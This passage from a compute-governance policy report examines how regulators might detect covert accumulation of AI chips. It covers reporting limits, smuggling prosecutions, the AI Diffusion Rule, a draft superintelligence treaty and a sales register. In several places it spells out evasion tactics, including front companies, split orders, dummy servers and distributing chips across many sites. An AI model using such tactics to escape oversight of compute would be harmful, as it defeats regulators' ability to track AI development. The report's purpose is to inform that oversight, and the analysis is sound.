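Seferis and Fist identify one case where the method fails, which is when the parts of a run can train while exchanging almost no data. They thought this unlikely, partly because the low-communication experiments they considered used models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers. Covenant-72B has since far exceeded that scale. Its participants exchanged updates once every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had exchanged everything at each step. A provider could probably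 still measure that traffic, but it would have to set a low limit, which more innocent customers would exceed.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) presents detection as harder. Participants in INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern. The paper concludes that low-communication methods make it much more feasible to split a training run among providers working at the same time, but describes the likelihood of anyone trying this as uncertain.

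Even if Seferis and Fist are right about the cloud, a GPU seller could not use their full method. A cloud provider can measure how hard its machines are working and how much data they exchange for as long as the customer rents them, but a GPU seller knows only what it shipped, to whom and when. There are also far more than ten businesses that sell graphics cards. Sellers could copy the first and simplest part of the method, adding up what each customer has bought, but only if they know who the customer is.

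Rahman is more hopeful, arguing that private organizations can't easily hide hardware purchases worth millions or billions of dollars, and that a regulator could audit any it suspects, much as enforcement agencies detect financial structuring. An audit would be a strong tool because a company's accounts may show all 2,900 purchases even if no seller saw more than one. But the regulator must first suspect the right company, and nobody knows how much structuring banks miss.

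### The buyers in the reports and the ones left out

A limit of eight GPUs per sale would expose any company that accumulated data-center servers in its own name, even if it spread its orders over many resellers. The buyer from the beginning of the report, who ordered 25 servers from each of 30 resellers, would appear in 30 reports. An agency could add them up and find the total of 6,000 GPUs, which no single seller would know. Sellers would not have to share information with one another or suspect anyone. But the limit would also produce many reports on universities and small firms that bought one server.

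The limit would miss people who bought gaming cards or small workstations seven at a time, and anyone who rented. It would at least make evasion harder. A company that could otherwise buy 540 servers would need thousands of small purchases and a training method that nobody has publicly shown to work with gaming cards at that scale. A limit on each buyer's yearly total would catch some of these small purchases if the buyer kept using the same name.

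But a company with a few dozen front companies would not need gaming cards. It could order ordinary servers through them and let the sellers report the sales. The agency would then have 540 accurate records of eight GPUs each, filed under names it did not recognize.

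## How have illegal buyers of AI chips hidden what they were doing?

Smugglers who send AI chips to China already use front companies, and the criminal cases against them are the best public evidence of how determined GPU buyers behave. These smugglers must hide where the chips are going because, since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export its most advanced chips to China. It refuses most applications, although it now considers some models, such as the H200, case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A developer who secretly accumulated GPUs inside the United States would have no forbidden destination to hide, and might behave quite differently.

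The known cases aren't a fair sample of smuggling, because the most careful smugglers may never appear in court. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations and gets nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes the share is probably between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

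### $2.5 billion of servers for one customer

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that the men directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers containing restricted Nvidia GPUs, supposedly for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 80,000 GPUs. The court papers call the buyer "Company-1," which Bloomberg identified as the Bangkok-based company OBON, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

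Supermicro could hardly have overlooked the size of these orders. One in every 20 dollars it earned from 2024 to 2025 came from this customer, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Allegedly, false documents concealed the real end user by naming Company-1 instead, while a shipping company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that servers reached the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

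Supermicro's compliance staff responded to Company-1's growing purchases by putting shipments on hold and beginning audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-center space.

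For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers that looked real but did not work. Sun and another broker later prepared some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers. When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not explain how they had first learned of the scheme.

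Sun has since pleaded guilty. As of early October 2026, Liaw had pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on November 2, and Chang was a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the men deceived it.

A report on these sales would have given the government the buyer's name and the number of GPUs, both of which Supermicro already knew. Liaw and Chang would have had little reason to block an accurate report, because they weren't hiding the number of servers.

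The government could still have checked whether OBON had room for its servers by comparing its reported GPU purchases with a list of data centers, much as tax investigators compare CTRs with tax returns. Officials told Bloomberg that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center space its servers would have needed, and that Nvidia should have noticed. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers operating. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a "red flag," and that startups can use servers to raise money for data-center space. That explanation is more plausible for a first large order than for two years of them.

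### Small American companies with large orders

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation of another smuggling network, led Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, to plead guilty on October 10, 2025. According to the US Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025.

The Wire China traced one of Hsu's orders through court documents. On January 15, 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. The order was for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, mounted on 300 baseboards of eight GPUs each.

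Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with a shipment of 32 baseboards. Lenovo knew the total, so the split did not hide the order's size from the seller, although it may look like structuring. The first shipment alone would have contained 256 GPUs, enough to trigger a report under a limit of 100 per sale. That report would have named Hao Global as the buyer but would not have shown that the deposit came from someone else.

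The network also used straw buyers and warehouses in the United States, according to a legal summary by Mondaq. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* reports that the network relabeled the GPUs "SANDKYAN" to get around export controls. Straw buyers mislead the seller at the time of purchase, before a false label can mislead anyone inspecting the shipment. The smugglers had a reason to use straw buyers even though no rule limited how many GPUs one person could buy. Prosecutors have also charged the head of a Virginia IT company and the owner of a New York technology company.

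Another front company, Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the US Department of Justice. In a case that became public in November 2025, prosecutors charged its two owners and two other people, alleging that the group sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia data-center GPU, to China. Fortune (2025) reports that these left in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement disrupted two more. According to the indictment, the conspirators found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another US company. One defendant's Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied some of the GPUs.

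In the Janford case, the government might have learned more from sales reports than any honest seller knew. The group ordered through at least two companies and bought from at least two suppliers, so an agency might have connected their purchases. The agency might also have wondered why a real estate company needed data-center GPUs. But a supplier who was part of the scheme could have left a sale out of its reports or described the buyer falsely.

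The most recent arrest, on October 1, 2026, was of Greg Lui, who owns the California technology company Earthmade Computer. He is charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The company allegedly bought the servers in 2023 and 2024. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* reports that US manufacturers received false documents naming permitted users and destinations.

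In January 2024, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say an alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official by email that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving servers, so their payments to Earthmade would have been a useful clue. Bank records would show those payments, but a report from the server manufacturer might not.

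STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) reports that Lui emailed an alleged co-conspirator about a Malaysian company that wanted 70 servers. The email included a form in which the company acknowledged that it could not send the servers to restricted destinations. The 27 servers were part of this request.

Lui pleaded not guilty on October 5, and a judge allowed his release on bail of about $1.5 million, according to World Journal's Chinese-language news report *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*. His lawyer argued that Lui was unlikely to flee because he had stayed despite knowing since 2025 that investigators were looking at a partner in New York.

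The 27 servers cost about $282,000 each, so $300 million would buy roughly 1,060 servers, or 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight. If the other orders were about the same size, there were around 40 of them, each for about 216 GPUs. A reporting threshold of 100 GPUs per sale would have flagged every order, and an agency could have added them up across manufacturers and learned that a small California reseller was handling thousands of GPUs. But resellers normally buy goods to sell to others, and the reports would have contained the same false destinations as the documents.

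### Sellers who asked about the user

In another case, prosecutors allege that Zheng, Kelly and English conspired to smuggle AI technology to China using an order in the name of a Thai company. The October 2023 order included 600 servers with chips from one California manufacturer. According to the US Department of Justice, the server maker handling the order noticed that Zheng's firm was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

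Both companies were already looking at the order, so a report that it contained 600 servers would not have helped them. They needed to find out whether the Thai buyer was real.

Nvidia has also sometimes checked orders because they were large. Epoch AI quotes an account of a broker, known as William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company. According to the account, the order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site where the customer installed the equipment. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 GPUs among those that smugglers allegedly diverted. If the account is right, the inspection did not stop the scheme.

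Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. US officials became suspicious after comparing the company's imports with the data-center capacity it had disclosed, Tom's Hardware reports. Singapore is investigating. The gap of about 50,000 GPUs does not prove that any went to China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

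Who controls Megaspeed is also uncertain. C4ADS, a US nonprofit that traces illicit trade, puts the company's Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion and says its owners may have ties to China (C4ADS 2026). A Chinese gaming company, 7Road Holdings, owned Megaspeed until 2023, when Swiftdata, a Singaporean company, bought it. Nobody has publicly established who owns Swiftdata. During the change, a Chinese businesswoman, Huang Le, was briefly the major shareholder, and a 2025 conference still listed her as Megaspeed's chairwoman. C4ADS gets most of its funding from the US government, according to Tom's Hardware, but its account of the ownership relies on corporate records that others can check.

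A sales report could have correctly listed Megaspeed as the buyer and counted every GPU without showing who was behind the purchases. The count would still have been useful, because officials needed to know how many GPUs Megaspeed had bought to notice that equipment might be missing.

### Six cards in a student's luggage

Some smugglers move very small quantities. A 26-year-old Chinese student flew from Singapore to China with six Nvidia cards among his belongings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. He declared them at $100 each, far below their real value, and neither country's customs officers objected. Epoch AI estimates that the six cards together had about as much computing power as two H100s.

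A limit of eight GPUs per sale would have missed the student even if he had bought all six from one shop. But he may have bought six because that was how many he wanted to carry, not because he was splitting a larger order.

Chinese universities and research institutes also buy in small numbers. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. In one example from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a state research institute bought four A100s for a communications platform. In another, Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800 data-center GPUs and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to help control a container terminal remotely. That request was still a tender, so the university may not have received them.

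Many of these purchases were part of large contracts covering many products, and the sellers were often regional companies with no established license to sell Nvidia products. The buyers put a few restricted chips into a large order, which is almost the opposite of structuring, where they would have divided a large order into small ones. They also left a public record, which C4ADS found in Chinese government documents. A US reporting rule probably would not have covered the final sale, from a Chinese reseller to a Chinese university, but it might have covered an earlier sale.

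Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in buying restricted GPUs, including shell companies, commercial middlemen and state-owned firms. The procurement notices often named the Nvidia products. Buyers in China had little reason to hide the chips from their own government's purchasing offices, regardless of what their suppliers told sellers abroad.

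C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server, but that figure is misleading because Tom's Hardware reports that one Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025.

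Small lots account for little of the quantity in the known cases. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes to about 157,000 GPUs, and includes these cases:

| Alleged case | GPUs diverted or missing |
|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 |
| William's order | 2,400 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 |
| A merchant in Shenzhen | 60 |
| The student | 6 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up more than four-fifths of the total. That share may reflect what investigators notice more than how people smuggle, since a missing shipment of 50,000 GPUs is easier to notice than six cards in a suitcase.

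Small sales could also make up a substantial part of chip smuggling. Epoch AI cites a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips in China, many with dozens to sell each month. If 70 distributors each sold 36 chips a month, they would sell about 30,000 a year, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024. However, some of these distributors may have been selling chips that entered China in large shipments, and Epoch AI says it is uncertain how much of their supply came that way.

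### Would a quantity limit have made them split their orders?

In the largest cases, the buyers placed big orders and the sellers invoiced them openly. A US company could send any number of servers to Malaysia or Singapore without a license, so a smuggler with a convincing front company had no reason to buy 12 at a time if the seller would supply 1,200. It is unclear from these cases whether the same buyers would have split their orders to avoid a reporting limit.

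There are signs that the group would have adapted to new rules. In January 2025, the US government announced that exporters would soon need licenses to ship AI chips to Southeast Asia. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" About a fifth of the shipments, by value, were then made in the few weeks before the rule was due to take effect. The government scrapped the rule, so nobody found out how the group would have dealt with it.

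ALX Solutions, another company under investigation, was apparently set up in response to new rules. It opened shortly after the government began to require licenses for the chips that its operators allegedly exported. The US Department of Justice says records show a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Epoch AI attributes about 1,600 H100s to the company. If they all went in 21 shipments, the average was about 76 chips, below a reporting limit of 100. There is no evidence that the company chose this size to avoid a report, but a smuggler can apparently run a business on shipments that small.

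Bank customers adapted just as quickly. Waldemar Ratzlaf, the gambler in the Supreme Court case, split his cash only after casino staff explained the reporting rule. His behavior before that conversation would have suggested that he preferred large transactions.

Splitting orders would have been much harder for some smugglers than for others. To keep each order below 100 GPUs, Janford could have bought its 400 A100s in five orders and Hsu his 2,400 GPUs in 25, but Company-1 would have needed more than 800 orders of 12 servers. If the rule added up each buyer's purchases, Company-1 would also have needed hundreds of other companies to place the orders, each with its own papers and a believable reason to want servers. Corrupt insiders at the seller could have approved some of these customers, but hundreds of new companies in Southeast Asia would have been hard to explain to everyone else.

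A limit could therefore slow down the largest schemes while having little effect on one the size of Janford's. It might also make some evidence harder to find. Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold because one customer was buying so much, and officials questioned Megaspeed because its imports were too large for its data centers. If those buyers had split their purchases among many front companies to stay under a limit, each company's purchases would have looked small enough to fit the business it claimed to be.

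## Should the limit apply to a sale, a buyer's yearly total or the chips held?

A limit on each sale ignores the customer's earlier purchases, so a company can stay below it by splitting an order, even in its own name. A rule could instead add up what one buyer receives in a year, or count the GPUs someone holds at one time. The US government has written rules of both kinds for AI chips, but dropped them before there was much public evidence of how buyers would respond.

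### A yearly limit of about 1,700 H100s

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country. Buyers that were neither in China nor headquartered there could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year without a license. US export rules use TPP to measure a chip's computing power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit was about 1,700 H100s a year. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), says this was well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models.

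According to AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a buyer could use any number of exporters, but all their shipments counted toward the same allowance. The rule also defined the buyer as the parent company that ultimately owned the chips, so a company could not get a second allowance by ordering through a subsidiary.

Before using the exception, an exporter had to get a signed statement that the buyer had not already received 26.9 million TPP under it that year. The exporter had to email BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. It also had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or just over 200 H100s. A buyer that reached the yearly limit also had to tell BIS.

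This procedure had a gap even for buyers who signed truthfully, because the statement did not have to say how much the buyer had already received. A company with 1,600 H100s could sign it and order another 1,600 from a new exporter, who would not know that the order broke the limit. The statement also needed only a general description of the chips, so BIS could not have calculated a total from the statements alone. The advance notices would have helped, but an order of 25 eight-GPU servers was just small enough to avoid one. BIS might have found these smaller orders in export filings, where exporters were to mark such shipments with a new code, according to the government notice *New BIS License Type C75*.

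*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, asked how BIS would catch false statements if it kept no record of its own. It also pointed out that a buyer with no allowance left could order through another company that still had some. The rule barred that company from passing the chips on under the exception, but exporters generally can't see whether a customer does so.

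The AI developer Anthropic raised a similar concern in *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, which said that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries and recommended a lower limit. Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls* describes the risk as buyers making several purchases just under the limit. That would get around a limit on each order, but the Diffusion Rule added a buyer's orders together, so to stay under the limit the purchases would have had to come from companies that appeared to have different owners.

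The company in the worked example, which needs 4,300 H100s, could have bought them through three such front companies. Two would have been enough if they had ordered in both December and January, because the count restarted each calendar year. A limit on purchases in any 12-month period would prevent this.

The company might not have needed front companies. The yearly limit did not apply inside the United States, and buyers based in 18 allied countries could use a different exception. Those buyers also had to sign a certificate, but the exporter had to send it to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A buyer headquartered in Ireland could therefore have received all 4,300 chips there, in its own name, without BIS seeing the certificate. The company could also have bought gaming cards, since a separate exception covered chips not designed or marketed for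 data centers.

Weaker chips can also add up to a lot of computing power. In August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which focuses on competition with China, warned the Commerce Department about "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips." It argued that export policy had paid too much attention to particular kinds of chips and too little to total computing power. A TPP total partly fixes this, but only for the chips it includes. The Diffusion Rule's total mostly left out chips below 4,800 TPP, unless they had a lot of computing power for their area.

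The Trump administration considered lowering the limit to 500 H100s, according to one source in InnovationAus' *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*. At that limit, the company would have needed nine front companies instead of three. But a lower limit makes more work for ordinary customers. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended that any changes to the rule keep small quantities easy to buy.

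Exporters did not have to comply with the rule until May 15, 2025, and that month the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In July, Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* reported that the administration might not replace it. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the department has since ruled out bringing it back, calling it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." So there is no record of how many buyers would have reached the limit, or how many new companies would have appeared just below it.

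The decision not to enforce the rule also caused confusion about who counts as the buyer. Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies could apparently buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license, which a former State Department official called "a HUGE problem," according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters need a license if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China or Macau, wherever the customer is. Asia Times reported that BIS said this had been the rule since November 2023. A yearly total needs a very clear definition of the buyer, because sellers can be unsure for a year whether to look at the subsidiary or the parent.

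### Counting the GPUs that someone holds

A yearly total misses slow accumulation. A company that buys 1,500 H100s a year for three years never reaches a yearly limit of 1,700 but ends up with 4,500. A rule that counts the chips a company holds would include all of them, along with any it bought second-hand or before the rule existed.

Executive Order 14110 and BIS's 2024 proposal to carry it out took this approach, with a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* describes this as an unprecedented use of the Act to regulate the commercial AI market.

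The threshold would not have revealed the company in the example, whose GPUs would have reached only about 4 percent of it. Under the same assumptions about speed, a cluster just below the threshold could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is 23 times what the company needs.

The more basic problem is that the holder files the report, and lowering the threshold would not change that. A seller usually has no reason to hide a sale, but someone secretly gathering GPUs can choose not to file. The agency would need another source of information to notice that a report was missing.

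*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require holders to declare their chips. Governments would compare these declarations with supply-chain records, intelligence and data on electricity use. They would also use whistleblowers and "challenge inspections" of suspect sites. If sales records showed that a company had received 200 GPUs but it had declared none, inspectors would have a reason to visit it.

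Under the draft's very low limit, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Unlike the other limits in this section, which only determine who files a report, this one bans larger unmonitored clusters.

The treaty would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. At 30 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly seven years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on chips therefore leaves small developers free to experiment but makes it slow for any one of them to train a large model unnoticed.

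The company could respond by putting 16 H100s, which fill two servers, at each of about 270 sites. No single site would exceed the chip limit or use enough power to attract much attention. But the company's training run would still be ten times larger than the treaty allowed, so any inspector or informer who connected the sites could expose it. Training across 270 sites would also be harder than buying through three front companies and then moving the chips into one building.

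| What the rule counts | Limit | How the company could stay within it |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one sale | Fewer than 100 | 45 orders in its own name |
| A buyer's total in a calendar year | 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s | 3 front companies |
| The same, with a lower limit | Fewer than 500 H100s | 9 front companies |
| The same, with a much lower limit | Fewer than 100 H100s | 45 front companies |
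| Computing power in one data center | 10²⁰ operations per second | One data center, with no splitting |
| H100s in one unmonitored place | 16 | About 270 places |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also list its drawbacks, including the risk that inspections leak sensitive information and that the agreement helps authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks to prevent human extinction, which they believe superintelligent AI could cause. Someone who only wants to know who is buying GPUs would struggle to justify inspecting every cluster larger than two servers.

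### What adding up sales would require

The Diffusion Rule mostly relied on buyers to add up their own purchases. An agency that wanted to add them up itself would need a central register of sales.

Sellers would have to report every sale of covered GPUs to the register, however small. Banks, by contrast, don't report most deposits below the limit to FinCEN. The threshold in a GPU register would determine only which buyers officials looked at.

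The register could only add up a buyer's purchases if each one were linked to the same buyer. Sellers would need to check customers' identities and record something more reliable than a name, such as a company registration number. They would also have to find out who owned the customer, or a parent company with ten subsidiaries would look like ten buyers. This may be the hardest part. It is still unclear, for example, who controls Megaspeed.

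Serial numbers would also keep the register from counting one GPU as three when it is sold to a distributor, then to a reseller, then to a final buyer. Inspectors would need to read the number from the chip itself rather than from a sticker, since the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

The same number could help track resales. The last owner on the register could remain responsible for a GPU until they reported selling it, as in many places with cars. An honest owner would then want to report a resale, because otherwise officials might ask them where the GPU was. Companies that only store or assemble chips would need a different arrangement. The Diffusion Rule's separate exception for manufacturers, for example, required them to count the chips entering and leaving each facility and update their records at least every six months.

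Foreign sellers are harder to cover. A buyer who wanted to stay out of a US register could order from a reseller in Singapore and keep the GPUs there, or ship them to the United States if importers did not have to register them. The United States already applies its export rules to many chips made abroad with American technology, and the Diffusion Rule would have extended this to advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world. These rules offer a legal model for requiring foreign sellers to report. But a small foreign reseller might not obey, particularly if its own government objected.

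If the register worked, using more sellers would no longer help an evader. The register would also expose frequent small purchases. If each of 50 straw buyers made 58 purchases of seven gaming cards, every seller would see small orders, but the register would show 50 people with 406 cards each.

The evader would therefore have to buy under more names, and each front company would need at least one person willing to lie. A lower yearly limit requires more front companies, which raises the risk that one of these people talks. The evader could probably find three people it trusted, but relying on 45 would be much riskier.

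### What happened with cold medicine

Pharmacies in the United States use a shared register to stop people from buying too much pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that can be made into methamphetamine. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) describes how the register adds up each customer's purchases across stores and prompts the clerk to refuse a sale that would exceed the legal limit. In the first seven months of 2012, the register blocked about 500,000 purchases in 17 states. But drug makers recruited other people, including students and homeless people, to buy the legal amount at several stores. In Tennessee, a group of at least eight people used more than 70 false IDs over nine months, and the register blocked only one of their purchases. Kentucky began electronic tracking in June 2008, and the number of drug labs and related sites that police found there rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011.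 A new small-batch method of making the drug also contributed to the increase, so the increase does not show that the register had no effect. The Tennessee Comptroller (2013), the state's auditor, found that trends in four states with tracking did not differ from those in other states with many labs.

Straw buyers might be even more affordable for GPUs than for medicine. GAO found that boxes of medicine bought for $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100, so illegal drug makers were willing to pay several times the shop price. A straw buyer who charged $10,000 to order a $300,000 server would add only about 3 percent to its price.

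On the other hand, officials can check on a GPU after the sale. Unlike cold medicine, which is used up when someone makes it into a drug, a server should still exist a year later. If a front company's records show that it owns 200 GPUs, an inspector can ask to see them and check their serial numbers. The company would have to keep the GPUs where it said they were, or explain why they were gone. Smugglers have allegedly used dummy servers to get past such visits, but setting up convincing dummies at 45 addresses would take far more work than at one.

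The register also helped police investigate people they already suspected. A Tennessee task force set up an alert for one suspect, received an email when he bought more medicine, and found that he had sold it to a drug maker in Mississippi. Officials could likewise search a GPU register for a name they got from an informer or a bank.

### Should it be a crime to split GPU purchases?

Bank customers commit a crime if they split a cash transaction to avoid a report, and Congress could create the same offense for GPU purchases. Without that offense, a rule that applied only to individual sales would be quite weak, because a company could openly place an order just below the limit every week.

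But prosecutors would have to prove why the buyer split the order. A university lab that buys six GPUs whenever it receives a grant leaves the same sales records as a company evading a limit of eight. IRS agents seized money from candy wholesalers and restaurants after treating a similar pattern in bank deposits as sufficient evidence.

With a register, Congress could make it a crime to conceal whom the GPUs were for. It would not need to punish splitting, since someone who divided an order among ten sellers in their own name would hide nothing. Many honest customers buy through contractors or leasing companies, and they could continue to do so if the intermediary named the real user. A concealment offense would be fairer than a ban on splitting because it would require a false statement or a deliberate omission, which nobody commits merely by buying a few GPUs at a time.

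It might also be easier to prove. In the Hao Global case, bank transfers showed that the deposit had come from someone else. Prosecutors could also offer straw buyers lighter sentences for naming the person who paid them. Some cases would still be doubtful, such as when a startup buys 50 GPUs, runs out of money and sells them a month later, so it would be unwise to let agents seize GPUs without a conviction, the way the IRS seized cash. A company that lost its servers could go out of business long before a court decided whether it had lied.

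The structuring offense would do little to stop front companies abroad, because their owners might never enter the United States. The government could forbid exporters to supply these companies, but the GPUs would already have arrived by then, and a new front company could take over.

### Limits that buyers don't know

A secret limit would be harder to plan around than a published one, but thousands of GPU sellers would have to know it to file reports, and one of them would probably leak it. Customers could also discover it by ordering ten GPUs, seeing whether the seller asked for extra details, and canceling if so. The Ratzlafs did much the same with their cashier's checks.

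A register avoids this problem because sellers report every sale in the same way. Only the agency needs to know the total at which it will examine a buyer, and it can change that total without telling sellers. The sale would also go ahead as usual, so the buyer would not learn that they had attracted attention.

Tennessee and Indiana once used systems that recorded excessive purchases of cold medicine without blocking them, and police found the records valuable because they could use them to get a search warrant. After both states adopted a register that blocks sales over the limit, officers told GAO that suspects had become harder to identify because they could no longer exceed it. The Diffusion Rule had a similar drawback, since buyers knew exactly how many GPUs they could have before they needed a license.

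The agency could also examine buyers below the limit at random, say 5 percent of them each year. If the company uses three front companies, the chance that the agency examines at least one is about 14 percent. With nine it is 37 percent, and with 45 it is 90 percent. These figures are more dependable than the earlier estimate of how often sellers would become suspicious, because the agency can choose each buyer independently. An examination may still find nothing wrong, especially if the front company is well prepared. But a low limit makes random checks more likely to reach an evader, because it forces the evader to use more names.

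Secrecy also makes abuse easier. Officials could examine a company because they disliked its owner and then claim that its purchases had reached a secret limit. A court or an independent inspector would need to see the limits and the list of companies examined.

### Who would be in the register

The register would have to record many people who had done nothing wrong to find a few hidden buyers. CTRs also record many such people, but the register would need to include small sales too. It would also contain information that CTRs do not, such as where a company keeps its equipment.

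A thief could use that information to find servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a competitor could use it to learn how quickly an AI company was expanding. Foreign customers may also be reluctant to give the US government such details. CSIS listed willingness to disclose trade secrets among the things foreign data centers would have to weigh before applying for the status that let them buy larger quantities under the Diffusion Rule.

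Congress could reduce the harm by limiting who can search the register and requiring a warrant to look up any buyer below the review level who wasn't chosen at random. The agency could also delete records of GPUs that are too old to matter for training.

Which GPUs the register covers would make the biggest difference. If it covered only data-center GPUs, it would mostly list companies, universities and public bodies, which already keep purchasing records and have less personal privacy to lose. If it also covered gaming cards, it would list millions of gamers. Leaving those cards out would let a determined buyer collect thousands of them unrecorded, but nobody has publicly shown that such a collection can train a model of the size in the example. If someone did, Congress could add the most powerful gaming cards later.

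## Can GPU sellers recognise and report suspicious orders?

A rule modeled on the suspicious activity report (SAR) would have sellers report any order they found suspicious, whatever its size, so buyers would have no fixed limit to stay below. A register would instead collect every sale and leave an agency to decide which were suspicious.

Sellers would need to know what to suspect. Banks look for signs of crime. Smuggling GPUs to China is a crime, and the official advice to sellers is about that. But a company that quietly accumulates GPUs inside the United States for its own use generally breaks no law, so a seller who guessed what it was doing would have no crime to report. Congress could change that by making it an offense to conceal whom the GPUs are for.

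### Eleven warning signs

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 signs that a customer may be evading the export rules. It doesn't specify which sellers could notice each sign, so the last column of this table is an estimate.

| Warning sign | What it could mean | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began | It may have started buying in order to supply China | A maker or large distributor with long sales records |
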